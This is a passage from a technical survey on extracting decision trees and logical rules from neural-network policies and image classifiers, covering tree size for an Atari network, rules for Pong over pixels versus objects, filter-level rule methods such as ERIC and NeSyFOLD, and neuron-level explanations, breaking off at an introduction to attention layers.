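Chang and colleagues used their trees for verification, which means proving that a policy will meet a goal, such as getting the car to the hilltop within 200 steps, from every starting point in a given range. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the original network for Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. But even with a single-hidden-unit network and its three-leaf tree, checking all time steps at once exceeded the limit of nearly 17 hours beyond 38 steps for the network and 64 for the tree. Tian,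 Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, encode the policy as a set of easily verified linear policies before training it, rather than converting a trained network.

Exact trees can also provide reusable skills. In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) treated every subtree as a policy. They turned these sub-policies into "options", which run a sub-policy for a set number of steps, and selected the ones that would have made earlier tasks easier to solve. In two grid-world problems, agents learned new tasks faster with these options than with options made from whole policies.

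A network with one hidden layer of $d$ units has $3^d$ sub-policies, counting every order in which the tree could test the units, so a network with two units has nine. Alikhasi and Lelis kept their networks small so that they could evaluate every sub-policy. The Atari network's 512-unit dense layer alone would have about $10^{244}$.

### How many leaves would the Atari tree have?

The Atari network has 21,632 hidden units, so its tree can have up to $2^{21{,}632}$ leaves, or about $10^{6{,}512}$. Aytekin called the $2^{64}$ branches from a first layer with 64 filters intractable. The Atari network's first layer has only 32 filters, but a filter can be on at one position and off at another, so this layer alone needs 12,800 tests.

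Removing impossible branches may not help much if the tree has to cover every possible input. The first layer has 28,224 inputs and only 12,800 units. If the units' weighted sums are linearly independent, each on-off combination has some grid of input numbers that produces it, although that grid may need pixel values darker than black or brighter than white. Known bounds on the typical number of regions don't help either. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier theory that bounds the average number in untrained networks by the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. With 100 units and two inputs, that bound is 10,000 regions instead of $2^{100}$, but for the Atari network it is about $10^{122{,}000}$, which is larger than the ceiling.

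The tree can be much smaller if it only has to cover actual play, because most grids of 28,224 numbers look like static and never appear in a game. The input for each decision falls into one region, so the 2.4 hours of play in the earlier ECLAIRE estimate can visit at most 130,065 regions.

Cohan and colleagues measured how many regions a policy passes through. They trained policies for four simulated robots that run, walk or swim, using networks with 32 to 192 hidden units. At each step they recorded the activation pattern and counted every region that a straight line to the next state would cross.

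The number of crossings grew roughly in proportion to the number of units and increased only slightly with depth. Long straight lines through the input space crossed about one boundary per unit. If the same held for the Atari network, such a line would cross around 22,000 regions. That is a large extrapolation, since these robots' policies took short lists of sensor values as input (17 numbers for one of them), not images.

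Training increased the number of region crossings along the finished policy's path by only about 50%. Cohan and colleagues had thought that regions might become much smaller and denser where the policy spends most of its time, because this would allow finer control. Paths produced by random actions crossed regions at a similar density to the finished policy's path. Networks that estimate values, as the Atari network does, followed much the same pattern.

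A tree limited to the visited regions would be small enough to store, but it might have almost as many leaves as the recording has distinct frames. A moving ball changes the pixels under many first-layer filters, and if even one unit switches on or off, the frame falls in a new region. The tree would then be little more than a list of frames, each with a linear function. It would also lose its advantage over a tree fitted to samples, because it would cover only what the agent has already done.

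Finding the linear function for one frame is much easier and doesn't require a tree. One can run the frame through the network, record the activation pattern and multiply out the layers. Monke and colleagues use the linear functions in their trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output, because they think the trees may be too complex to understand. For an Atari frame, each action's function has 28,224 weights, so a game with 18 actions has 508,032 in total. These weights are exact for that frame, but they can change when a single unit switches on or off.

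### What would the tests look like?

Even a short path through the tree would be hard to read. Tests in the worked example combined two inputs, but a test in the Atari tree combines every pixel value in the unit's receptive field, across all four frames:

| Layer | Tests on a full path | Pixel values in each test | Weights on a full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 12,800 | 256 | 3.3 million |
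| Convolution 2 | 5,184 | 1,600 | 8.3 million |
| Convolution 3 | 3,136 | 5,184 | 16.3 million |
| Dense | 512 | 28,224 | 14.5 million |

A path that tests every unit would contain about 42 million weights and would explain the action for only one region. Removing redundant tests would shorten the path but wouldn't make the remaining tests simpler.

The test for a given unit also changes across the tree. A second-layer unit receives input from 512 first-layer units, and its effective weights depend on which of them are on. In principle, that one unit could need up to $2^{512}$ (about $10^{154}$) different tests, so a person couldn't learn what it responds to in one branch and then recognise it in others.

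Splitting each weighted sum into tests on single inputs would make the tree larger still. The condition $x_1 - x_2 > 5$ from the worked example has a diagonal boundary, while tests on $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone can only produce vertical and horizontal ones. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, five rules reproduce the condition exactly: IF $x_1 \ge 6$ AND $x_2 \le 0$, IF $x_1 \ge 7$ AND $x_2 \le 1$, and so on up to IF $x_1 \ge 10$ AND $x_2 \le 4$. If the inputs can take any value, no finite number of such rules can reproduce it exactly.

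## Why do rules about pixels fail to explain a decision?

A short rule about pixels can be perfectly faithful to the network without explaining its decisions. For example, a reader can check whether the rule "IF the pixel at row 31, column 40 of frame 3 is brighter than 0.4 THEN move up" applies to a given frame, but can't learn from it which object made the pixel bright or what the policy would do if that object were somewhere else. Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules didn't have this problem, because a biologist could understand their conditions.

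In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish tables, where each column means something by itself (a patient's age, say), from raw data such as images, where a single pixel is not useful on its own. A model that uses few inputs is usually easier to interpret when the data is a table, but this generally isn't true for photographs. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. If the same is true of game screens, shortening the rules, as CGX does, would not make them meaningful. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) go further, writing that raw pixels would make meaningful interpretation "impossible".

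### What a single pixel leaves out

The meaning of a bright pixel depends on the pixels around it. In Pong, it might belong to the ball, a paddle or a wall. Suppose the ball is one pixel in size and the paddle is several pixels tall, in the same shade. A rule then needs three conditions just to recognise the ball, because it must test that one pixel is bright and that the pixels directly above and below it are dark. Some pixels are less ambiguous, such as those in a column that only the paddle normally reaches.

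Those three conditions also cover only one position of the ball. The ball can appear almost anywhere on the 84×84 grid, so a rule about it may need up to 7,056 copies. A convolutional network avoids this repetition by sharing weights across positions, but rules over pixels have no equivalent. Rules learned from recorded frames may miss positions the ball never reached in those frames.

Measuring velocity takes at least two frames. If a ball is at row 31, column 40 in one frame and at row 32, column 42 in the next, it has moved one row down and two columns right. A pixel rule has to test both positions. In an 84-by-84 image, if the ball moves at most five rows and five columns between frames, "the ball is moving right" covers 405 pairs of columns and 894 pairs of rows, or 362,070 combinations. A rule that uses the ball's coordinates needs only one subtraction, which is how Sieusahai and Guzdial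 compute velocity.

Many pixels also carry the same information. If the paddle is two pixels wide, the two pixels in each of its rows are always bright or dark together. A rule with one condition on each of five paddle rows could use either pixel in each row, so it has $2^5 = 32$ versions that give the same output on every frame. Fidelity can't show which version is closest to what the network computes, and a reader who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the neighbouring pixels.

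The statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models are about equally accurate. With tabular data, Rudin and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a large set of accurate models is more likely to include one that people can understand. The effect is less helpful here because all 32 versions are about pixels.

### "The ball is higher than the paddle"

How well a rule explains a decision depends heavily on what its conditions can refer to, as a simplified game of Pong shows. The ball and the paddle are single points on an 84×84 grid, with row 1 at the top. The paddle moves up and down in a fixed column and is dimmer than the ball, so brightness distinguishes them. The policy moves up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle.

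With conditions on bright pixels, each rule names one position for the ball and one for the paddle. There are 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 ways to place the ball in a higher row than the paddle, and the ball can be in any of 84 columns. The number of rules is therefore

$$84 \times \frac{84 \times 83}{2} = 292{,}824$$

Testing for the absence of the ball reduces the number of rules but makes them much longer. For each paddle position, one rule can check that the ball is not in the paddle's row or any row below it. This takes 83 rules, but the longest has 6,973 conditions, and together they have nearly 293,000.

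Now suppose the inputs are the ball's row and the paddle's row, and each condition compares one of them with a threshold. This also takes 83 rules, but each has only two conditions:

- IF ball row ≤ 1 AND paddle row ≥ 2 THEN up
- IF ball row ≤ 2 AND paddle row ≥ 3 THEN up
- and so on, until IF ball row ≤ 83 AND paddle row ≥ 84 THEN up

No smaller set of rules is exact. A rule that covered both "ball in row 10, paddle in row 11" and "ball in row 20, paddle in row 21" would also cover "ball in row 20, paddle in row 11", where the ball is lower than the paddle. Nine evenly spaced rules would cover 91% of the pairs of rows in which the ball is higher. They would miss only cases where the two are nearly level, within eight rows of each other.

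One rule is enough if its condition can test the difference between the ball's row and the paddle's row: IF ball row − paddle row < 0 THEN up.

| What a condition can test | Rules needed | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one pixel shows the ball or the paddle | 292,824 | 2 |
| One object's row | 83 | 2 |
| The difference between two rows | 1 | 1 |

All three rule sets describe the same policy exactly. A better extraction algorithm might find the 83 rules faster, or find the nine instead, but it can't find the single rule unless the rule conditions can express the difference. So the vocabulary affects the length of the rules more than the extraction algorithm does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that trees with algebraic expressions at their nodes can represent more complex functions than ordinary decision trees.

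Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, used evolutionary search to build decision trees over object coordinates. Their best Pong tree had three conditions. Without frame-skipping, the method reached the maximum score of 21, but with frame-skipping it averaged −6.97.

A short rule about objects can still be puzzling. One of the tree's three conditions compares the ball's y coordinate with the paddle's x coordinate. Because the paddle moves along only one axis, this condition may just compare the ball's y coordinate with a fixed threshold.

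### Propositional and relational rules

The methods in earlier sections extract propositional rules, in which each condition tests a fixed set of inputs. The single Pong rule is strictly propositional too, since "ball row − paddle row" is a number computed from two particular objects. A relational rule uses variables that can stand for any object.

*When RL and Control meet* (Nowé, 2025) includes an example from the relational reinforcement learning of Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens. The task is to stack blocks, and the predicate above(A, B) is true when block A is above block B. The policy cannot refer to particular blocks, so what it learns about A and B applies to any pair. With ten blocks, a propositional version would need 90 inputs, one for each ordered pair. An eleventh block would add 20 more, but the relational rule would stay the same. A game with many similar enemies has the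 same structure.

Someone has to supply the predicates, though. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher et al., 2021) warns that a poor choice can prevent a relational agent from learning any good policy. Rules extracted from an existing network may also use concepts that the network doesn't. For example, "the ball is higher than the paddle" might predict every move even if the network computes something else that happens to coincide with it.

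### What happened when trees were fitted to images

An early response was to use decision trees that test the whole image at once. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave each node a filter with one weight for every pixel in the image. The probability of taking the right-hand branch at node $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

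where $x$ is the image, $w_i$ the filter, $b_i$ a constant, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a number that makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree's answer comes from the leaf with the highest probability, and the explanation is the list of filters on the path to it.

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on MNIST, the handwritten digits that DeepRED struggled with. A tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when they trained it on the correct labels, and 96.76% when they used distillation, which trained it to imitate a convolutional network. The network itself reached 99.21%, so the distilled tree made about four times as many errors.

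Some of the filters were easy to understand. In a smaller tree, one node only had to separate threes from eights, and its filter picked out the two areas where extra strokes would turn a three into an eight. This probably worked because MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a given pixel tends to play the same role in every image. When a ball moves across the screen, the same pixel can play different roles in different frames. The explanations are also longer than they look, because each of the eight filters on a path through the deeper tree has 784 weights.

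In principle, a single filter of this kind could express the whole Pong rule. It would give each pixel in the paddle's column a weight equal to its row number, and every other pixel a weight equal to minus its row number. On a black screen with the ball outside the paddle's column, the weighted sum, adjusted for the difference in brightness, is the paddle's row minus the ball's row. This is positive exactly when the ball is higher than the paddle. So the long rule sets come from testing pixels one at a time, and a tree that can weigh all the pixels together doesn't need 292,824 rules. The filter would look like a smooth gradient with one column reversed. Someone who already suspected the rule might recognise it, but training might not produce such a clean pattern.

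Frosst and Hinton described the tree as working "in a completely different way" from the network. They proposed using it in the network's place when explanations matter, and didn't claim that it showed how the network worked.

In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees* (2019), Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues distilled a policy network for the Mario AI benchmark, a version of Super Mario for testing game-playing programs, into soft decision trees. They examined which inputs led to which action probabilities and, according to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), displayed the trees' filters as heatmaps. They called the work "preliminary steps".

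Such heatmaps show which parts of the image matter, but not what those parts must contain. Coppens and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the filters highlight which features are important, whereas rules test the features' actual values. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) was more critical, finding it unclear whether the trees adequately explained the Mario policy and pointing out that the method doesn't extract rules.

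The same survey describes a more direct comparison of named inputs and pixels. Liu and colleagues fitted "linear model U-trees", which have a linear formula at each leaf, to the action values of trained networks. For Mountain Car, this produced rules with ranges for position and velocity. One rule covers the car as it moves left up the hill, where pushing left has the highest value because it prepares for the final run to the right. For Flappy Bird, where each frame had 80×80 pixels, the survey's example is a set of marked image patches rather than a rule of this kind. The patches fell on the bird and the pipes, and a person still had to work out what they meant.

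Later attempts changed the structure of the trees. In *Dromen computers over neurale bomen?*, Deproost let the tree's structure adapt during training on Atari games instead of choosing its size in advance, which gave smaller models. Silva and colleagues trained soft trees directly by reinforcement learning, then converted them into ordinary trees with yes-or-no tests. Custode and Iacca report that this conversion, which makes the trees much easier to interpret, significantly reduced performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports better results with INTERPRETER, which produces compact tree programs. On a range of tasks, these programs matched the policies they imitated, and the researchers could edit them to correct unwanted behaviour on Atari games.

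More recent work focuses more on the vocabulary of the rules. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier tree methods needed hand-designed features or structured inputs, and addresses this with models trained on both images and text. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, base distillation on concepts.

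### When rules over a grid can be read

Rules can be easy to interpret even when the inputs form a grid. Frosst and Hinton also trained a soft tree to predict the outcome of Connect Four games from the state of the board. It reached only 80.6% accuracy, but its first filter separated games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre. This filter was easy to interpret because each input described a square on the board, and a square means the same thing in every game.

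Mario is a clearer case because Coppens and colleagues obtained readable rules from a policy for the game in their 2021 paper. The policy's input was a 10×10 grid of cells around Mario, each with one of 24 labels, such as "brick", "red coin" or "empty". One of the ten rules in their first set was "IF (1, 5)=BRICK AND (1, 0)=COIN RED THEN RIGHT". The numbers give each cell's position relative to Mario, so a reader can find both objects on the screen.

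This grid removes some of the difficulties with pixels. Each label is meaningful on its own, and because the grid moves with Mario, the same rule applies wherever he is in the level. But a coin one cell further away still needs a different condition, and the grid doesn't record which way an enemy is moving. Some rules are also less informative than the one about the coin. The first is to jump if three particular cells are empty, which is easy to check but doesn't make clear why Mario should jump.

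The labels came from the game's emulator, so neither the network nor the rule learner had to work them out from an image. For inputs without a clear meaning, Coppens and colleagues suggest using one description of the state for the policy and another, which people can understand, for the rules.

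## Can rules be written over convolutional filters instead of pixels?

The labels in the Mario example came from the game's emulator, but a convolutional network's own filters could also provide symbols for rules. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears in the image. In the later layers of a network that classifies photographs, that pattern is often an object or part of one. A rule could treat a filter as "on" when it responds strongly, for instance "IF filter 54 is on AND filter 3 is off THEN class 2". If filter 54 responds to bathtubs, filter 3 responds to beds and class 2 is "bathroom", people can read the rule as "an image with a bathtub and no bed shows a bathroom".

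Writing rules over convolutional filters would greatly reduce the number of inputs to the rule learner. The last convolutional layer of the Atari network has 64 filters, so the learner would have 64 yes/no columns instead of 28,224 grey levels. The network would still have to compute the yes/no values. The rules would replace only the dense layer and the output layer, but those two layers hold about 95% of the network's weights.

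### M-of-N rules for one layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and Garcez tested whether short rules can describe the units of such a network at all. Like Towell and Shavlik, they explain one unit at a time with M-of-N rules. The method has four steps:

1. Turn the unit into a yes/no statement by choosing a threshold. The best threshold is the one with the highest information gain, which means that it most reduces the uncertainty about the network's answer.
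2. Choose a threshold for each incoming unit in the same way, this time to reduce the uncertainty about the statement from step 1.
3. If an incoming unit has a negative weight, reverse its condition to "is below the threshold".
4. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first. For every N, and every M up to N, form the rule "at least M of the first N conditions hold". Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

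Sorting the inputs leaves far fewer M-of-N rules to search. A first-layer Atari filter has about $10^{77}$ subsets of inputs but only 32,896 candidate rules after sorting, and a dense unit with 3,136 inputs has 4.9 million candidates. The sorted search is guaranteed to find the best M-of-N rule if every combination of input values can occur. This guarantee doesn't hold when inputs are correlated, and neighbouring positions in video frames are strongly correlated.

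The loss balances error against length:

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R)$$

$E(R)$ is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for complexity. To measure complexity, Odense and Garcez write the rule out as separate AND rules and count the conditions. "At least 2 of 3" becomes three rules with two conditions each, so it counts as six. In general the count is $M\binom{N}{M}$, and the complexity is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the largest possible count:

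$$C(R) = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(k\binom{n}{k}\right)}, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of incoming units. A single condition has a complexity of 0, and the longest possible rule has a complexity of 1.

One of their examples is a first-layer filter from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The filter covers 5×5 pixels, so $n$ is 25. The most complex rule they extracted was 5-of-13, which would take 6,435 conditions to write out and has a complexity of 0.49. With a mild penalty the best rule was 3-of-4, which has a complexity of 0.14 and 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty left a single condition with about five times the error.

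The filter has 784 units, one for each position in the image, but the method explains only one of them. It picks the unit whose threshold gives the most information about the network's answer and uses the rule for that unit to represent the whole filter. Here the unit was near the edge of the image, and its information gain was 0.015, less than 1% of the uncertainty in a choice between ten equally common classes. So even this unit barely narrows down the answer. Its rule also may not hold elsewhere in the feature map, because other positions can have different thresholds.

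Bad rules could result from a poor search. To check this, Odense and Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal rules, on small networks. For the first layer of a network that rates cars, CORELS reached 87.3% accuracy in 1,800 seconds, while the M-of-N search reached 85.4% in one second with slightly simpler rules. CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA promoter network with only 25 hidden units.

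### Simple rules for the outputs, poor rules for the hidden units

The main experiments used three networks trained on MNIST digits, each with two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 units and an output layer. One used ReLU units in its convolutional layers, and another used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. The third trained its first three layers as an autoencoder, learning to reconstruct images before it learned to classify them. Odense and Garcez gave the rules for each layer the network's true activations from the layer before, so errors could not build up. A full chain of rules from pixels to answer would probably do worse.

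The dense layer was the hardest to describe. In the ReLU and tanh networks, its rules had a higher minimum error than those for the convolutional layers, and allowing more complex rules didn't eliminate this error. Odense and Garcez think that many of the layer's inputs matter too little individually to include in a rule but together have a real effect on the result. The ReLU network, which uses the same activation function as the Atari network, needed more complex rules than the tanh network for similar accuracy, possibly because tanh levels off and leaves fewer inputs of marginal importance.

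The output layer was much easier, as results for three datasets show:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the network. (The paper's text gives an error of "0.013%" for MNIST, which fits the table only if 0.013 is a fraction, or 1.3%.)

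These percentages are less impressive than they look because each rule covers only one output unit. If the unit's threshold separates one digit from the other nine, a rule that always outputs "no" is right about 90% of the time. If ten rules are each wrong on 1.3% of images, up to 13% of images could have at least one wrong rule.

The paper's abstract calls the autoencoder's output layer highly explainable, which contradicts the results section, where no rules of any complexity were accurate for that layer. The autoencoder's dense layer was easier to describe than those of the other two networks. How a network learned its features therefore seems to affect which layers rules can be extracted from, even when the architecture is the same.

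Odense and Garcez also tested the rules on 1,000 adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool the network. The network misclassified all of them, but the most complex MNIST rules classified 376 correctly. They saw this as a possible defence against such attacks. It is worrying if the rules are meant to explain the network, because rules that agreed with the network on 99.6% of ordinary images disagreed with it on at least 37.6% of the adversarial ones.

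For the Atari network, rules for the output layer would have conditions such as "dense unit 212 is above 0.7". The dense units have no names, and the method described dense layers worse than any other kind. Odense and Garcez suggest explaining the relevant units in other ways, such as by measuring which inputs affect them most.

### One bit for each filter

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) avoids the dense layers by writing rules directly over the filters of a convolutional layer. It reduces each filter's feature map to one bit, which is on if the sum of the map's absolute values is above that filter's average over the training images. The rules come from a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these bits.

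ERIC was tested on VGG16, a standard image classifier with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. Each test involved telling apart three kinds of road scene, and the tests covered all ten ways of choosing three kinds from five. With the best settings, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network on validation images, though the gap ranged from 0.1 to 20.8 points. Each rule set had between 25 and 36 rules, with five or six conditions per rule.

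To name a filter, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images that activated it most strongly. Some filters were easy to label, such as those for cars, crowds and tree tops. They labelled one "grey" and another, whose images had no obvious common feature, "TreesMisc". One rule using these names is "IF crowd AND no grass THEN street". It helps explain why both the network and the rules misclassified a photograph of a forest as a street, since the photograph contained people and no grass.

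The filter names can be misleading. A filter counts as "on" whenever its response is above average, which can happen for images quite unlike the ten used to name it, so the "crowd" condition could be true for a photograph with no crowd.

ERIC can also extract rules for several convolutional layers, using filters in one layer as conditions for filters in the next. But as Townsend and colleagues added layers, accuracy fell and the rule set grew exponentially, the same problem that made DeepRED impractical.

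*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) also reduces each filter to one bit, but it sets the threshold and learns the rules differently. It measures a filter's response as the square root of the map's summed squares, and sets the threshold at 0.6 times the filter's average response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. It replaces the tree with a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M, which produces general rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". This gives shorter rule sets.

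NeSyFOLD also labels filters automatically, using images in which people have marked the object each pixel belongs to. For each filter, it takes the ten images that produce the strongest response, keeps the regions where the filter responds, and measures how much of those regions each kind of object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the filter might become "cabinets, door". When Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by hand, they counted a label as correct if any of its objects was visible in the region, so longer labels were more likely to pass. Labeling filters this way for an Atari game would require marked frames from that game.

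The table gives fidelity, with the total number of conditions in brackets. The last column shows results after the network was retrained so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class.

| Task | Network accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% (52) | 93% (28) | 93% (12) |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65% (171) | 67% (131) | 70% (30) |
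| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39% (208) | 46% (131) | 49% (65) |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% (626) | 75% (418) | 85% (99) |

The comparison between systems is only approximate, because ERIC's code is proprietary and Padalkar and colleagues took its figures from earlier papers. They attribute the fall in fidelity to the conversion into bits, since more classes need more filters and each conversion loses information. But fidelity was higher for 43 traffic signs than for ten kinds of room, which they attribute to the signs' clear edges. Atari graphics also have clear edges, so the 4 to 18 actions in an Atari game may not be an obstacle in themselves.

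In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) assign a set of filters to each class and train the network so that these filters output values near 1 for that class and near 0 otherwise. Rounding these values to 0 or 1 then loses little information. Compared with NeSyFOLD on a retrained network, accuracy rose by 9% and rule sets shrank by 53% on average, and the rules came within 3% of the original network's accuracy. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) extended rule extraction to image networks that use attention.

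This training produces a new network, so the rules don't explain the original one. In a policy, the classes would be actions, and the training could also make the rules less informative. If it forces filter 7 to be on only when the right move is "up", the rule "IF filter 7 is on THEN up" is short and faithful, but it doesn't identify what on the screen makes "up" the right move.

### What the bit leaves out

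Both ERIC and NeSyFOLD combine the responses from every position in a feature map into one bit, so the bit doesn't depend on where the responses occurred. Suppose a filter in the Atari network responds only to the ball in Pong, with a value of 5 at one position in its 7×7 map and zero elsewhere. The total is 5 whether the ball is at the top of the screen or the bottom. In ERIC, two responses of 2.5 also add up to 5, so one strong response can't be told apart from two weaker ones.

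A controller usually needs the positions of objects, while a classifier can often do without them because a bathtub suggests a bathroom wherever it appears in the photograph. In the simplified Pong game, the policy moves up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle. A ball filter and a paddle filter would both be on in every frame, so any rules over those two bits would always choose the same action. If all pairs of rows are equally likely, the best such rule never moves up and matches the policy 50.6% of the time.

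A unit in the third convolutional layer covers 36×36 pixels, so one filter might respond to a ball just above a paddle, and its bit would then be useful in a rule. But no unit in that layer covers both objects when they are further apart. The dense layer can still combine information about them, because each of its units has a separate weight for each of the 49 positions in each of the 64 maps.

Rules could also keep the positions by using one bit for each unit, or 3,136 bits. If, for simplicity, the seven rows of the map divide the screen into bands of 12 pixel rows, the Pong policy takes 147 rules, such as "IF the ball filter is on at row 2, column 5 AND the paddle filter is on at row 4, column 7 THEN up". These rules cover 87% of the cases in which the ball is higher than the paddle and miss those in which both are in the same band. This is far fewer than the 292,824 rules about pixels,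 but each combination of positions still needs its own rule, and real filters overlap much more than these bands do.

Bologna and Fossati used single units as conditions in rules for an image classifier. According to Townsend and colleagues, Bologna and Fossati made predictions only with the rules for the dense layers, because working with individual units in the convolutional layers was too complex.

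### Does a filter stand for one thing?

So far, this section has assumed that each filter has one meaning. Networks often use distributed representations instead, in which a concept is represented by a pattern across several units and each unit helps represent several concepts.

Suppose the ball activates filters 1 and 2, the paddle activates filters 2 and 3, and the wall activates filters 1 and 3, each with a strength of 1. No filter represents a single object, but when only one object is visible, the pair of active filters identifies it. When two objects are visible, their activations add up. Ball and paddle give (1, 2, 1), and ball and wall give (2, 1, 1). The next layer can distinguish these strengths, but converting them to bits gives (on, on, on) in both cases. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would separate the two cases, but then no filter would be on when only one object is visible.

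Frosst and Hinton argued against trying to explain networks through their individual hidden units. In their view, it is possible to understand what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and what effect a unit in the last hidden layer has. In the layers between, a unit's effect depends on what all the other units in its layer are doing, so it has no clear role. They added that networks rely on a great many weak regularities in the training data, and that nothing in the network distinguishes the real ones from accidents of the sample. They designed soft decision trees to avoid having to explain hidden units.

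Odense and Garcez tested this pessimism and found it partly justified. In the dense hidden layer, many inputs each mattered a little, much as Frosst and Hinton would expect. The output layer did not show this pattern, and Odense and Garcez concluded that rule extraction can still explain parts of a network. This conflicts with Frosst and Hinton's position less than it seems to, because rules for the output layer describe the effects of the last hidden units, which Frosst and Hinton had already said were understandable. Rule extraction failed at describing what activates those units.

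ERIC's results partly support the more optimistic view, since many filters in its last convolutional layer responded to recognisable things. But Townsend and colleagues accept that filters and concepts may not match one to one, and NeSyFOLD allows several objects in a label for the same reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) treats neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated concepts as a central obstacle. It reviews methods that separate the mixed signals, such as sparse autoencoders, and systems that turn a network's representations into logical rules. If the separation works, rules could use the separated features as conditions instead of raw filters.

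### Formulas for single neurons in reinforcement learning

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for logical descriptions of single neurons in networks that choose actions. They used two tasks with named inputs. Blackjack has three: the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace. LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, has eight, including the craft's position, speed and angle, and whether each leg touches the ground.

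The method first divides each continuous input into four ranges, placing the boundaries where the agent's estimate of its future reward changes most. For vertical speed, the ranges correspond roughly to fast descent, slow descent, hovering and ascent. The method then searches for a formula that is true when the neuron is on, using AND, OR and NOT to combine up to five conditions on these ranges. It scores each formula by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the neuron is on and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one holds.

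Some neurons had simple descriptions, such as one in LunarLander that matched "left leg AND right leg on the ground" with a score of 0.984. Another scored 0.999, but its formula combined rotation, sideways speed, altitude and leg contact in five conditions, so a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee a simple meaning. Neurons that are nearly always on also tend to score high, because any formula that is nearly always true will match them. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that were on in fewer than 5% of states but mention no upper limit.

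Jiang and colleagues tested the descriptions by changing the inputs that a formula mentions. One neuron responded when the lander was to the right of the pad. When they moved the lander to the left of the pad, the neuron switched off and the agent changed from the left engine to the main engine. They consider this causal evidence for the neuron's role, but moving the lander also changes the input to every other neuron, so the test can't show which neurons changed the action. It does show that the controller's action depends on position, which a one-bit filter discards.

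They also found that the average score fell steadily as the layers became wider, even though all the networks solved the task. They suggest that wider networks spread what they learn across more units, so they analysed a network with only 64 units in each layer, compared with 512 in the Atari network's dense layer.

Jiang and colleagues leave visual inputs to future work. Odense and Garcez, ERIC and NeSyFOLD all worked with classifiers, so none of these studies reports filter-level rules extracted from a policy that acts on images.

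## What does attention add to the difficulty?

A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, so Odense and Garcez could sort a unit's inputs by weight to find short rules. An attention layer recalculates how much each position counts whenever the input changes, so its positions have no fixed weights to sort by.

The layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for each of $n$ positions, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. In a language model a position holds a word or part of a word, and in an image network it covers a region of the image. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of all the values:

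$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

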